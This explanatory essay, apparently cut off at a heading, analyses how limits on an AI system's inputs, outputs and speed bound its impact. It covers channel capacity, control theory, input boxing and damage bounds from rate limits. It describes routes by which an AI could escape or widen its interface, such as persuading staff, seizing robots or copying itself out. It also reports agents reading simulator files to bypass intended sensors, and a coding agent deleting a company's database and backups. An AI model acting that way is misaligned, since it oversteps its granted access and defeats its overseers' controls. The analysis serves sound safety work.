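# Limits on an AI system's inputs, outputs and speed, and how far they bound what it can do

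## What counts as an input, an output and speed, and what is claimed about them

An AI system affects the world only through what it can sense, what it can send or move, and how fast it can do both. Some people who study AI risk argue that limits on these bound what any AI system can do, however intelligent, and that developers and regulators should set the limits deliberately. Others answer that a capable system needs very little bandwidth to do a great deal, or that it would find ways to get more.

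The same language model can work in very different settings. In a chat window, it receives typed questions and returns text. It can advise someone with a stuck drawer, but that person has to open the drawer.

A model can also be given a computer on which to run code and a connection to the internet. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) includes an anecdote about a man who left such a system alone with a software bug. When he came back, the system had found the bug. It had also opened browsers, written its own tool for taking screenshots, built a page that reproduced the bug and started a local web server to collect measurements.

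In a third setting, *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) connected two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to robots without retraining their models. The agent received camera images, positioned a virtual gripper overlaid on the scene, checked the picture, and then sent the position to a controller that moved the robot's gripper. The agents turned on a stove and opened a drawer in simulation, and also ran a real mobile robot. So a model that can only describe how to open a drawer when used in a chat window can open one through this interface, with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its responses). Success still depended heavily on the choice of model. On the same interface, Codex succeeded 38%, 73% and 100% of the time with three successively stronger models from OpenAI.

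### The terms

A channel is any path by which information or action passes between an AI system and its surroundings. A sensor is a device or software link through which the system observes, and an actuator is one through which it acts, so a web browser is both. A system's interface is all of its channels, sensors and actuators. A model's harness is the software around it that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions.

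This way of describing an agent dates back at least to Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes this definition and grades AI agents on "efficacy", the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment. It treats efficacy as separate from autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction. The grades of efficacy run from observation only to comprehensive impact, and depend partly on whether the environment is simulated, mediated or physical.

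Bandwidth is how much information a channel can carry, in bits per second. Reach is how large an effect a single output can have through the people and machines that receive it. A robot interface that accepts the words "grasp the red cube" needs only a few bytes, because lower-level software works out the whole movement. An interface that expects every joint position needs far more data for the same result. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) notes that coding agents' success on robots depends on the interface's level of abstraction.

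Speed can mean latency or throughput. Latency is the delay between an event and the system's response to it. Throughput is how many actions or words a system completes per unit of time, counting all copies running at once. Adding copies raises throughput without reducing latency. For example, a thousand copies that each send one message a minute will send 1.44 million messages a day in total, but no copy gets a reply any sooner.

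The speed at which an AI system reasons is different from the speed at which it acts. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists intelligence, interfaces, speed and number of copies as separate properties of the "powerful AI" he expects. He supposes that such a system would take in information and generate actions at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but that the response time of the physical world, or of the software it interacts with, may slow it down. Suppose a job takes ten minutes of reasoning and five minutes of arm movement. Reasoning ten times faster cuts the total from fifteen minutes to six, but even faster reasoning can't bring it below five unless the system also finds a shorter movement.

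An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to a system. The word came into writing on AI risk in this sense with Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research. Internet access is their standard example. They needed the word because "capability" was doing too many jobs, and they split that into three as well:

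- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances at all. A chatbot saved in cold storage is still absolutely capable of chatting.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. The chatbot in storage has none, and a model without internet access cannot browse the web even if it knows how.
- Reachable capabilities add whatever the system could do after obtaining further affordances from where it stands. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but with a browser it could find a calculator.

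New affordances expand a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but don't change its absolute capabilities. A capability lever is a setting outside the model that raises or lowers what the system can do without changing the model. Examples include switching off internet access and setting a rate limit, which caps the number of actions, requests or words in a given time.

### A strong claim and a weak claim

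The strong claim is that a narrow interface caps a system's impact at any level of intelligence. Its plainest statement comes from Bill Jackson, who posts on Substack as billjackson7, in *Interface bound agents #3*. His example of a narrow interface is a single servo motor, and his examples of a wide one are full text and audio, or a physical body. He imagines a robot that has to arrange ten objects on an eight-by-eight grid. Each object needs two three-bit numbers to fix its place, which makes 60 bits in all, and a robot that can send its motors one bit per second therefore needs at least a minute. If vibration shifts the objects off their squares within about ten seconds, the robot can never finish, no matter how intelligent it is. (Information theory supplies general theorems behind this.)

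Jackson presents the series as tentative. He heads the preceding post, *Interface-bound agents #2*, with "Exploring the idea!", says he is new to control theory, and expects some of the mathematical details to be wrong.

The strong claim is attractive because one proof would cover every model, removing the need to forecast how intelligent AI will become. The online essay *The Power of Intelligence* makes the underlying point that any limit on a superintelligence with as much computing power as one likes, subject only to the laws of physics, also limits everything less intelligent.

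But "impact" can mean either how precisely a system controls outcomes or how large those outcomes are. Bandwidth limits the precision, while the size depends on what the system's outputs can affect. Jackson's robot succeeds only if ten objects end up in ten exact places, but most harm doesn't require such precision. A one-bit channel wired to a floodgate can open the floodgate. The strong claim is therefore well supported for precise control, but applying it to harm requires the further premise that the narrow channel doesn't control anything with large effects.

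The weak claim is that, among systems of equal ability, those with narrower interfaces are likely to have less impact. It allows exceptions, so a single counterexample such as the floodgate does not refute it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take this kind of position in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that greater capability does not by itself make AI more dangerous, because a system's effects also depend on the actions it is allowed to take, the people using it and the safeguards around it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly treats autonomy as something a designer chooses, however capable the model is.

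It is less clear how long the weak claim will stay useful. Sharkey and colleagues draw absolute capabilities and affordances as independent axes, but they warn that the two may start to rise together in very capable systems. Such systems are more likely to be targeted for theft and more likely to be able to copy themselves out of the computers that hold them. A narrow interface would then give less protection when it was most needed. There is weak evidence of something similar in robotics. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models on manipulation tasks while varying how much the interface did for them. According to *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), the higher-level interface helped small models most, so stronger models apparently depended less on it. This should not carry much weight, because tasks like lifting cubes are very different from causing a catastrophe.

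### Why anyone would use these limits as levers

The main reason is that people can establish little about the inside of a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, divide the causes of a loss of control over AI into "intrinsic" factors, which are a system's capabilities and propensities, and "extrinsic" factors, which are the setting in which people deploy it, its affordances, and its permissions to use them. They concentrate on the extrinsic factors because researchers understand the intrinsic ones poorly. One difficulty, according to Sharkey and colleagues, is that tests of behaviour can show that a model has a capability but cannot show conclusively that it lacks one. Testing what a model tends to do is harder still, since a tester would have to cover a representative sample of all the situations the model might encounter.

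A rate limit avoids much of this because it admits the same number of requests per hour whether the model is helpful, confused or hostile. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this idea a design goal: a system's impact should stay bounded and interruptible even if the system is scheming against the people who run it.

An operator can also measure interface limits from a log, in units such as requests per hour, bits per second and milliseconds of delay, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki concede that neither AI capability nor society's capacity to control it has an agreed scale. The operator can adjust these limits in small steps. Sharkey and colleagues suggest requiring a system to ask a human before it uses the internet, spends money, creates new instances or runs code. They also suggest releasing systems in stages, to trusted testers before the public. And an operator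 can withdraw internet access within hours of granting it.

These advantages are real but incomplete. Withdrawing a system's access does not recall an email it has already sent. Publishing a model's weights gives affordances to everyone who downloads them, and no one can collect the copies afterwards. Operators can also measure only the channels they know about. Hu and colleagues intended their robot agents to sense objects through cameras, but found that the file system was another input, because agents with file access may try to read the objects' exact positions from the simulator's source files. They therefore switched off general file access and internet search when they tested the agents.

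The levers have a price as well, since a system without hands cannot open the drawer for the person who wanted it opened.

### Two routes to large effects

Jackson distinguishes two ways a system that starts with a narrow interface could still have a large effect. It could use the interface it already has, as in his example of an AI that designs a dangerous virus and emails the design to a synthesis laboratory. Or it could widen the interface, then use the added power to widen it again, and so on. His "recursive privilege escalation hypothesis" is the claim that an arbitrarily intelligent agent with a narrow interface will generally be able to widen it in this way. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

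The email example works through reach, because the message is small and the laboratory's staff and equipment do the remaining work. Amodei relies on the same mechanism when he considers the objection that AI has no body. He points out that people already do many things for others they have never met, and that an AI system could take control of existing robots such as self-driving cars. Taking over the cars, though, would be widening. The two routes can combine, as when a system sends a persuasive message through a channel it has and the person who reads it connects the system to another.

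Jackson lists four parts of an interface that a system could improve: the sensors, the input channel, the output channel and the actuators. He defines improving sensors or actuators as making a physical change, such as putting cameras throughout a factory or adding another robot to the fleet. A system might make the change itself or convince a human to make it, and he notes that the human may agree simply because the addition is useful. Improving a channel means getting more out of the same hardware. For example, an AI might recover sound from a silent video by tracking the tiny vibrations of objects in the picture. Jackson calls this widening the channel, but it seems more natural to call it better use of an existing channel, since the camera delivers the same pixels as before. The classification matters because a rule against new hardware would not stop an AI from doing this.

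The two routes generally call for different defences. A bandwidth cap does little against a short, dangerous email, so it is better to check what the email contains or who may receive it. Preventing widening depends mainly on decisions about granting access, and on security that stops a system from taking access nobody granted. Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to review every proposal to change a system's affordances, and Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more of them. The strong claim holds only if both routes are closed, because if either is open, a narrow initial interface guarantees little about the eventual outcome.

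### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorems can cover every level of intelligence at once, which no experiment can do, but they hold only under their assumptions. Someone still has to check that a real system's interface will stay fixed, that the list of its channels is complete, and that the harm in question needs as many bits as assumed.

Controlled experiments keep the model constant, change its interface or speed, and measure the difference in performance. Hu and colleagues, for example, compared their agent with a baseline that got the same images and the same controller but had to commit to each movement without first trying it on the virtual gripper. Such experiments can show how much an interface affects a particular model's performance on particular tasks, but they can't establish how much it would affect models that nobody has built. Failures are also weaker evidence than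 successes, because a model that fails through a narrow interface may later succeed with a better prompt.

Fields that automated earlier have records of how limits on machines performed over years of ordinary use, including under commercial pressure to relax them. Laboratory tests of AI models cannot reproduce those conditions. The comparison is imperfect because most of those machines could not look for a way around their limits.

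One verified case of an AI system acting beyond its intended channels is enough to refute the claim that this cannot happen. It doesn't show how often it happens, because people rarely report uneventful runs, and it may not show whether a wider interface or a more capable model was responsible. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step of a route to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole route. If a system talked an employee into giving it internet access, that would be good evidence that persuasion can widen an interface, but it would not show how much harm the system could then do.

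## What information theory and control theory prove about narrow channels

Jackson's robot fails because of simple arithmetic that applies well beyond robots. Since the 1940s, information theory and control theory have produced several theorems about what anyone can do through a limited channel. These theorems hold for every possible program at the end of the channel, as the strong claim requires. They limit how many outcomes a system can choose between, or how closely it can hold something to a target, but they don't account for how much damage an outcome does.

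### How much gets through

Both theories measure information in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so n bits settle a choice among 2ⁿ. Entropy, written H, is roughly the number of bits needed on average to identify the value of something uncertain. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is how much learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X.

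Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, showed that every noisy channel has a capacity. This is the highest rate at which the channel can carry information reliably. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) gives the standard definition, in which X is what the sender puts in, Y is what the receiver gets, and the maximum runs over every way of choosing the inputs:

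C = max I(X; Y)

For a link with random background noise, the capacity is C = W log₂(1 + S/N), where W is the range of frequencies in hertz and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A telephone line with a 3,000-hertz range and a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Better codes can approach that rate but not exceed it.

The data processing inequality covers what happens after the information arrives. If a sensor reading Y depends on the true state X, and an estimate Z depends only on Y, then

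I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Thinking about a sensor reading can't add information about the world that the reading lacks. Jackson gives the example of an AI that receives sound sampled 100 times a second. Sampling at that rate captures frequencies only up to 50 hertz. Speech lies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz, so the system can't follow a conversation, however intelligent it is, though it could at 8,000 samples a second.

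The inequality limits a system to what is in the data, which may be more than the people who supplied the data realise. For example, an AI might recover sound from the silent video without violating the inequality, because the vibrations were already in the pixels. Anyone who relies on the inequality as a safeguard therefore has to know what the sensor picks up, and its label is a poor guide to that.

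### The grid example

Jackson's robot needs 60 bits to place its 10 objects on the 8 by 8 grid, which takes 60 seconds at 1 bit per second. But vibration moves the objects off their squares within about 10 seconds. In that time the robot can send only 10 bits, enough to choose among 1,024 of the roughly billion billion possible arrangements. To place every object before vibration moves them, it would need at least 6 bits per second.

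The figure of 60 bits depends on what the task requires. It assumes that two objects can share a square, and if they can't, the figure drops to 59. If the objects are also interchangeable, so that only the pattern of occupied squares matters, it drops to about 37. If an engineer has already stored the desired arrangement in the motor controller, the robot needs only one bit, the signal to start. Jackson's conclusion holds for a robot that must be able to produce any arrangement on demand through motors with no stored arrangement, but it is much weaker for a robot that only has to trigger an arrangement somebody else prepared.

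### Steering something that moves by itself

Keeping the objects in place is a separate problem from putting them there. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), gave the basic result. His law of requisite variety is that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The regulator must then use some response for at least D/R of the disturbances, and each of those ends differently. At least D/R outcomes therefore remain possible. In bits,

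H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

Suppose the vibration knocks each of the 10 objects one square in one of four directions every 10 seconds. Each shake then adds 2 bits of disorder per object, or 20 bits in total, while the robot receives only 10 bits of commands in that time. Even if the objects started in a perfect arrangement, at least 10 bits of disorder would remain after the robot responded to the first shake.

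Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, use requisite variety more broadly, to include how much physical power a system has, how often it can intervene, and whether its decision-making uses that power. This seems right for practical purposes, since a regulator that has the correct response but a motor too weak to carry it out does no better than one without the response. But the extra conditions have no formula.

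Ashby's law limits the responses. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a limit on the observations. Controllers either act without looking, like a heater on a timer, or look first, like a thermostat. Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

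Here ΔH is the amount by which the controller reduces the system's disorder, and I(X; C) is the information it gathers about the system's state X. Each bit of that information lets the controller remove at most one more bit of disorder than it could without observing the system.

Their example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can only leave it alone or flip it. Without looking, the controller cannot reduce the disorder, because the switch is still equally likely to be at 0 or 1 after a flip. If the controller looks first, it can always leave the switch at 0, so one bit of observation removes one bit of disorder. Their later work also covers faulty sensors. A sensor that is wrong 10% of the time supplies about 0.53 bits, so about 0.47 bits of disorder remain.

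The open-loop term matters as much as the information. If the controller also had a reset button that sent the switch to 0 from either position, it would not need to observe the switch. Touchette and Lloyd point out that information is necessary in their example only because neither action, leaving the switch alone or flipping it, merges the two states into one. They also say that reducing disorder is only a prerequisite for control, since a system can settle reliably into the wrong state.

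In their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd specify that the open-loop term is the most disorder that a blind action could remove from any starting distribution, which may be far more than it could remove from the actual one. An action that is nearly useless to a blind controller may be extremely powerful once the controller knows a little more. One bit of information can therefore yield more than one bit of improvement over what the controller could do without it, contrary to the popular version of the theorem.

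### The minimum bit rate for keeping something steady

A pole balanced on a hinge falls faster the further it leans, so whoever balances it must keep sending corrections. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate. Take a single quantity whose error doubles at every time step. If the controller knows the error to within an interval of some width, that interval will be twice as wide one step later, and one bit is just enough to say which half the error is in. The controller thus needs one bit per step to stand still. For a system with several such quantities, multiplied at each step by factors λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the necessary rate is

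R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, counting only the factors larger than 1 in size

If each step doubles one quantity, quadruples another and halves a third, the controller needs more than 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 bits per step. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) attributes this formula to several independent authors, who proved it for linear systems without noise. According to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014), the critical rate depends only on the product of the unstable factors, so a more skilled controller can't lower it.

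Balancing a one-metre pole with its weight at the top, free to fall only left or right, requires at least about 4.5 bits per second, so Jackson's robot, limited to one bit per second, could never do it.

*Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) notes that disturbances and slow communication can raise the necessary bit rate but never lower it. In a noisy channel, a garbled correction does harm while the error keeps growing, so Shannon's capacity is no longer the right measure. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* replaces it with anytime capacity, a stricter measure that also accounts for how quickly messages become reliable. Each unstable part of the system then needs its own reliable stream of messages.

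*Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) explains that limits derived from information theory hold for any stabilising controller that uses only past and present information, including one trained by reinforcement learning. Older results in control theory often assumed a simple linear controller, which would exclude controllers built with modern machine learning.

The argument is weaker about the system under control, because the simple formula applies to linear systems, and markets, power grids and governments are not linear. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* explains that, for nonlinear systems, keeping the state near a point, keeping it within a region and stabilising it from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. More of the research has also gone into designing schemes that work than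 into proving what can't work. These results therefore can't be expected to give a minimum bit rate for taking over a country.

Keeping the pole up takes at least 4.5 bits per second, but letting it fall takes none. This difference is important for safety because the theorem limits a system that has to hold something steady against its natural tendency, but gives no protection against a system whose goal is only to make that thing fail. Chin and colleagues make the related point that people can lose control of things they care about through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control.

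### Chaos and prediction

A system might try to compensate for a narrow channel by predicting further ahead, so that it needs fewer observations. Chaos limits how far this can go. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so the time for which a forecast stays useful is roughly

t = (1/λ) log₂(acceptable error / initial error)

where λ is the number of doublings per unit of time. Suppose forecast errors double every day. A sensor a thousand times more precise then buys ten more days. To get another ten days, it would have to be a million times more precise than the original.

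In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this to argue that some abilities have limits at any level of intelligence. Their main example is the weather. After about ten days, detailed forecasts become worse than historical averages. Better instruments would help a little by reducing the initial uncertainty, but some of that uncertainty comes from quantum effects that no instrument can remove.

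This is a solid argument against a system that plans everything from one look at the world, but it is less useful against a system that only needs averages. Someone who sends a thousand fraudulent emails, for example, doesn't need to know which recipient will reply. Heninger and Johnson say that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the details are not, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. They also think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make precise, long-term manipulation of a person harder. That claim is more speculative because, as they acknowledge, nobody has settled whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

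Chaos can even help a controller that keeps measuring the system. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a well-known method of controlling chaos on the logistic map, a one-line equation whose values jump erratically between 0 and 1. The controller waited until the value wandered close to an unstable resting point, then made small adjustments to the equation's one parameter to keep it there. Control began at step 50, and the value stayed put until step 150, when they switched the controller off and the erratic motion returned at once. By their theorem, the controller has to gather at least as many bits per step as the chaos creates. Small adjustments are then enough, but even a perfect understanding of the equation can't make up for gathering less information.

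### Counting what an agent can do

The results so far concern particular tasks. Empowerment measures an agent's influence without specifying a task. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its own sensors report later:

E = max I(actions; later observations)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, so empowerment is a property of the agent's situation, and the agent need not act in the way that achieves the maximum. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) explains that capacity in effect counts the different next states the agent can bring about, and is zero if every action leads to the same one. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes how an agent can raise its empowerment by moving to a better position. In the terms used here, that includes moving to where it has more channels.

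*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an upper bound of T log₂|A| bits on the empowerment of an agent that chooses among |A| actions at each of T steps. For example, an agent that sets a two-position motor ten times has an empowerment of at most 10 bits. This is probably the cleanest version of the strong claim, because it needs no assumption about intelligence and an operator can calculate it from the list of permitted actions.

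Ruiz-Serra and colleagues studied how this relates to power in the ordinary sense of getting what one wants. They proved that the relation runs in one direction, a result that generalizes the grid argument. If a person can reliably attain any one of many separate goals, the channel from the person's actions to the world must carry enough bits to distinguish the goals. Sixty-four goals would take close to 6 bits.

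A channel can carry many bits without helping a person get what they want. If someone scrambles the wiring of an eight-button control panel so that no button does what its label says, an observer who knows the wiring can still tell from the result which button a person pressed. The panel therefore carries 3 bits, but a person who trusts the labels never gets what they want. Similarly, an assistant told to maximise a person's empowerment might give them influence over many things they don't care about. In simulations of random environments, empowerment and the other two measures in the paper were somewhat correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

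The paper is about preserving human power, but the same gap affects the use of empowerment as a safety limit, because the number of bits doesn't measure how dangerous a system is. A system with many bits of empowerment may control only the colours on a screen. An agent whose only possible action is to open a floodgate has an empowerment of log₂ 1, which is zero.

### Input boxing and the password

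Most proposals for containing an AI system restrict its outputs. Input boxing restricts what it can find out. Its proponents build on Touchette and Lloyd's theorem and reason as follows. An agent's information at time T consists of what it started with, plus what it has gathered, minus what it has used up:

I(T) = I(0) + gathered − used

Suppose some outcome, such as escaping from its computer, requires an agent to have at least I(X) bits of information about its surroundings. If the agent's inputs have supplied only I(T) bits, and I(T) is less than I(X), the agent can't bring the outcome about. This holds even if the agent has perfect logic and extracts everything its data contain, because logic doesn't create new facts about the world. The argument's proponents acknowledge that restricting the inputs is hard in practice. For example, a cheap camera intended only for reading instructions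 might also pick up the vibrations of nearby voices.

The best-known objection to the idea that n bits of observation can add at most n bits of influence is a counterexample about a password. In it, a channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password will succeed about once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so the channel carries on average about a billionth of a bit per use. A sender who has observed the password can send the full million bits, so 50 bits of observation have added almost a million bits of influence.

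Touchette and Lloyd's theorem still holds in this case because of the condition in their longer paper. Suppose that entering the right password sets a million random switches to zero. If a controller enters a password blindly and it happens to match the lock, that action removes a million bits of disorder. The open-loop term is therefore already a million bits, all of them due to the lock mechanism, and the 50 bits of observation are added to that. The resulting bound is too loose to offer any reassurance.

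Proponents of input boxing reply that a password is useful only because it gives access to further information, which a properly boxed agent couldn't get either. They add that the password's use at any given moment is limited by the information in it plus whatever the agent already knew. The first claim doesn't fit the example, because the sender already has the million-bit message and needs only the password to send it. The second claim is reasonable, but it is true only if "whatever the agent already knew" includes everything the agent might want to send.

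*On the Capacity Advantage of a Single Bit* (Langberg and Effros, 2016) shows that a network that operates forever can gain capacity from a link that carries only one bit over all time. In the network it studies, two senders share a line that garbles certain combinations of symbols. A helper sees both messages in advance and uses one bit to tell the first sender whether to send its message unchanged or with capital and small letters swapped, whichever leaves less ambiguity. The helper also sends the receiver a small, fixed number of bits. With this help, the senders can transmit at 1.24 and 1 bits per use. Without it, they can't reach even 1.19 and 0.97. Because the help consists of a fixed number of single-bit links, which can be added one at a time, Langberg and Effros conclude that at least one of them must have enlarged the capacity by itself.

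The network is artificial, and the result applies only under a strict standard that requires every possible message to get through. It still shows that the value of a bit depends on the network that receives it, so adding up the bandwidth of a system's channels can badly underestimate their joint effect. The paper fixes in advance when the bit is sent, because a sender who could choose the time could use it to convey more information. For example, a button that a system may press once, at any second within a 1,024-second window, looks like a one-bit channel but carries 10 bits.

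### What a trained model already knows

The starting term, I(0), is therefore very important. It is close to zero for Jackson's imaginary robot but very large for a language model. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds up to 1.6 trillion bits. A sensor that delivers one bit per second would take about 50,000 years to supply that much. Much of the model's storage is surely redundant or irrelevant to any given plan, so 1.6 trillion is only an upper limit, but the same sensor would still need about 50 years to deliver a thousandth of it.

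Restricting such a model's sensors after training is therefore a weak form of input boxing. The model has already learned about chemistry, programming languages, common security mistakes and the habits of people who answer emails. Even a small amount of this general knowledge is useful in many situations, because a short description of a law of nature or a widely used program applies in millions of places. To lower I(0), a developer would have to remove material before training. A later section describes experiments that test how well such filtering works.

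The model can't contain anything that was random or undecided when its training ended and that nobody has told it since. It doesn't know which squares the objects have drifted to, or a password that a machine generated this morning. For facts like these the bound is exact. A system that tries a thousand random guesses a second at a 50-bit password would need about 36,000 years to try them all, and being more intelligent wouldn't speed it up, provided the password really is random and the system has no other way in. Ordinary computer security already depends on this. Input boxing is probably most defensible as a way to keep particular secrets from a system. Keeping the system ignorant of the world looks unrealistic for any model trained on a large part of the internet.

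### Small signals with large effects

Shannon's formula gives the same capacity to a one-bit signal that switches on a lamp and to one that opens a floodgate, because neither it nor the other formulas measure the size of the effect a signal triggers. The floodgate signal has a large effect because people built a dam and filled the reservoir, and the signal determines only whether the gate opens. Checking what is connected to the far end of a channel is a matter of engineering and institutions, and the theorems don't help with it.

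Human behaviour requires few bits. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates its rate at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist types about 2 words per second, at 5 characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. One record-holder at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded took about 5.5 seconds to memorise one of roughly 2⁶⁵ possible positions, a rate of just under 12 bits per second. Across a dozen activities, the paper's estimates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects.

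These numbers include only information that affects the outcome of a task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. The estimate therefore measures how fast a person makes choices that matter to the task, and is a poor guide to how much raw data the nerves carry. Zheng and Meister put the input from the senses at about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times that estimate. They cannot fully explain the difference.

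At 10 bits per second, a person's output over a year of sixteen-hour days is about 26 megabytes. Generals, central bankers and computer criminals have all worked within roughly that limit. An operator who capped an AI system's output at the human rate would still allow it 120 words a minute, which is enough to write malicious code or order a chemical. The comparison is imperfect because a person's few bits of output draw on a very rich stream of input, and the body handles the fine details of movement automatically. Without these, 10 bits per second would achieve less. But for a language model connected to the internet, training can substitute for the rich input, and the software that carries out its commands can substitute for the body.

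To prevent harm by itself, a cap on bandwidth would have to be far below what people use every day, and a system capped that low would be nearly useless as an assistant. The theorems offer protection in narrower cases, where the harm requires precise control of something fast or unstable, or knowledge of a secret the system can't get.

The same figures apply to human supervisors. Zheng and Meister estimate that people read at 28 to 45 bits per second. By their measure of one bit per character, an AI system that writes 50 words a second produces about 250 bits per second. A person trying to read it all will fall further and further behind, and by Ashby's law, a supervisor who can't tell the outputs apart can't give each one the response it needs.

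## How speed bounds the harm done before anyone responds

A supervisor who falls behind in reading an AI system's output will notice a mistake late, and the system may keep acting until then. Four numbers limit how much harm it can do in that time:

harm before a stop ≤ copies × actions per unit of time × largest harm per action × time until someone stops it

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy supplies, with limits of one order a minute and $500 an order. If the agent starts buying useless goods and someone stops it after 4 hours, it has placed at most 240 orders and lost at most $120,000. If someone stops it after 30 minutes, the most it can lose is $15,000. A hundred copies, each with the same limits, could lose up to $12 million in 4 hours.

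The bound doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence or intentions, as long as the limits hold. It is the maximum possible loss and doesn't measure how likely a loss is.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) proposed a similar measure for weapons that select their own targets. His "damage potential" is the damage a failing system could do before a human operator could correct it. It depends on how hazardous the task is, how fast the system works and how long the correction takes. A weapon that waits for approval before each attack can do little damage after a failure, if the person approving notices the failure. An unsupervised weapon could, in the extreme case, keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, just as the purchasing agent could keep spending until its account is empty. Scharre also warns that many weapons of the same type may fail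 at once. Copies of one AI model likewise share its weaknesses, which is a good reason to multiply by the number of copies.

Halving any of the four terms halves the bound, but some are easier to halve than others. Stopping the agent after 30 minutes instead of 4 hours divides the bound by eight. For the same reduction, the company would otherwise have to limit the agent to one order every eight minutes or to $62.50 an order, and either limit might block purchases the company wants. The time until someone stops the agent is therefore usually the easiest term to reduce, especially if an automatic alarm can do the checking. The exception is a limit set far above what the work requires. If the agent normally places ten orders a day, restricting it to one an hour barely affects its work and divides the bound by 60.

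The time term is longer than the gap between checks. Scharre points out that communicating, understanding that something is wrong and deciding what to do all take time. If someone checks every 4 hours, takes 20 minutes to recognise the problem and takes 10 more to cut off the agent's access, the worst case is a loss of $135,000 over 4.5 hours. The period over which the rate limit applies also matters. A limit of 1,440 orders a day has the same average as one order a minute, but it would let the agent place all 1,440 at once and lose $720,000 before anyone checked.

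### Where the bound fails to protect

A rate limit doesn't stop the first action. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single request to the company's cloud provider deleted both the database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. The founder said the provider's software accepted such a request without confirmation and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, which cautions that some details of the story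 came from the chatbot itself.

A limit of one request an hour would have made no difference. The formula still holds, but the largest harm per action is the loss of everything the company has stored, so the bound is too high to be useful. Lowering it would have required a confirmation step, backups the agent couldn't reach, or a one-day delay before each deletion took effect. The harm per action must also include whatever happens after the agent stops, since nine seconds of activity led to a 30-hour outage.

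The formula also assumes that harms simply add up. Suppose the company has $100,000 in its account and needs $50,000 of it for Friday's wages. The first 100 bad orders cost $500 each. The next one leaves too little for the wages, so the company may lose staff as well as money, which nobody could have predicted from the price of a single order. The same is true of leaked secrets. Once half the bits of the 50-bit password from the previous section had leaked, guessing the rest at a thousand guesses a second would take only about nine hours, rather than 36,000 years. A rate limit only delays when the total passes the threshold, so preventing that requires a cap on the total.

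Operators can also go wrong by setting limits per copy. If each copy may place one order a minute and the agent can start new copies, nothing limits the number of copies or the total loss. A limit of one order a minute on the account that all the copies share would keep the 4-hour bound at $120,000, however many copies are running. That limit still doesn't bound the combined loss when several companies' agents make the same mistake, because each company limits only its own account.

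### How fast machines write and people read

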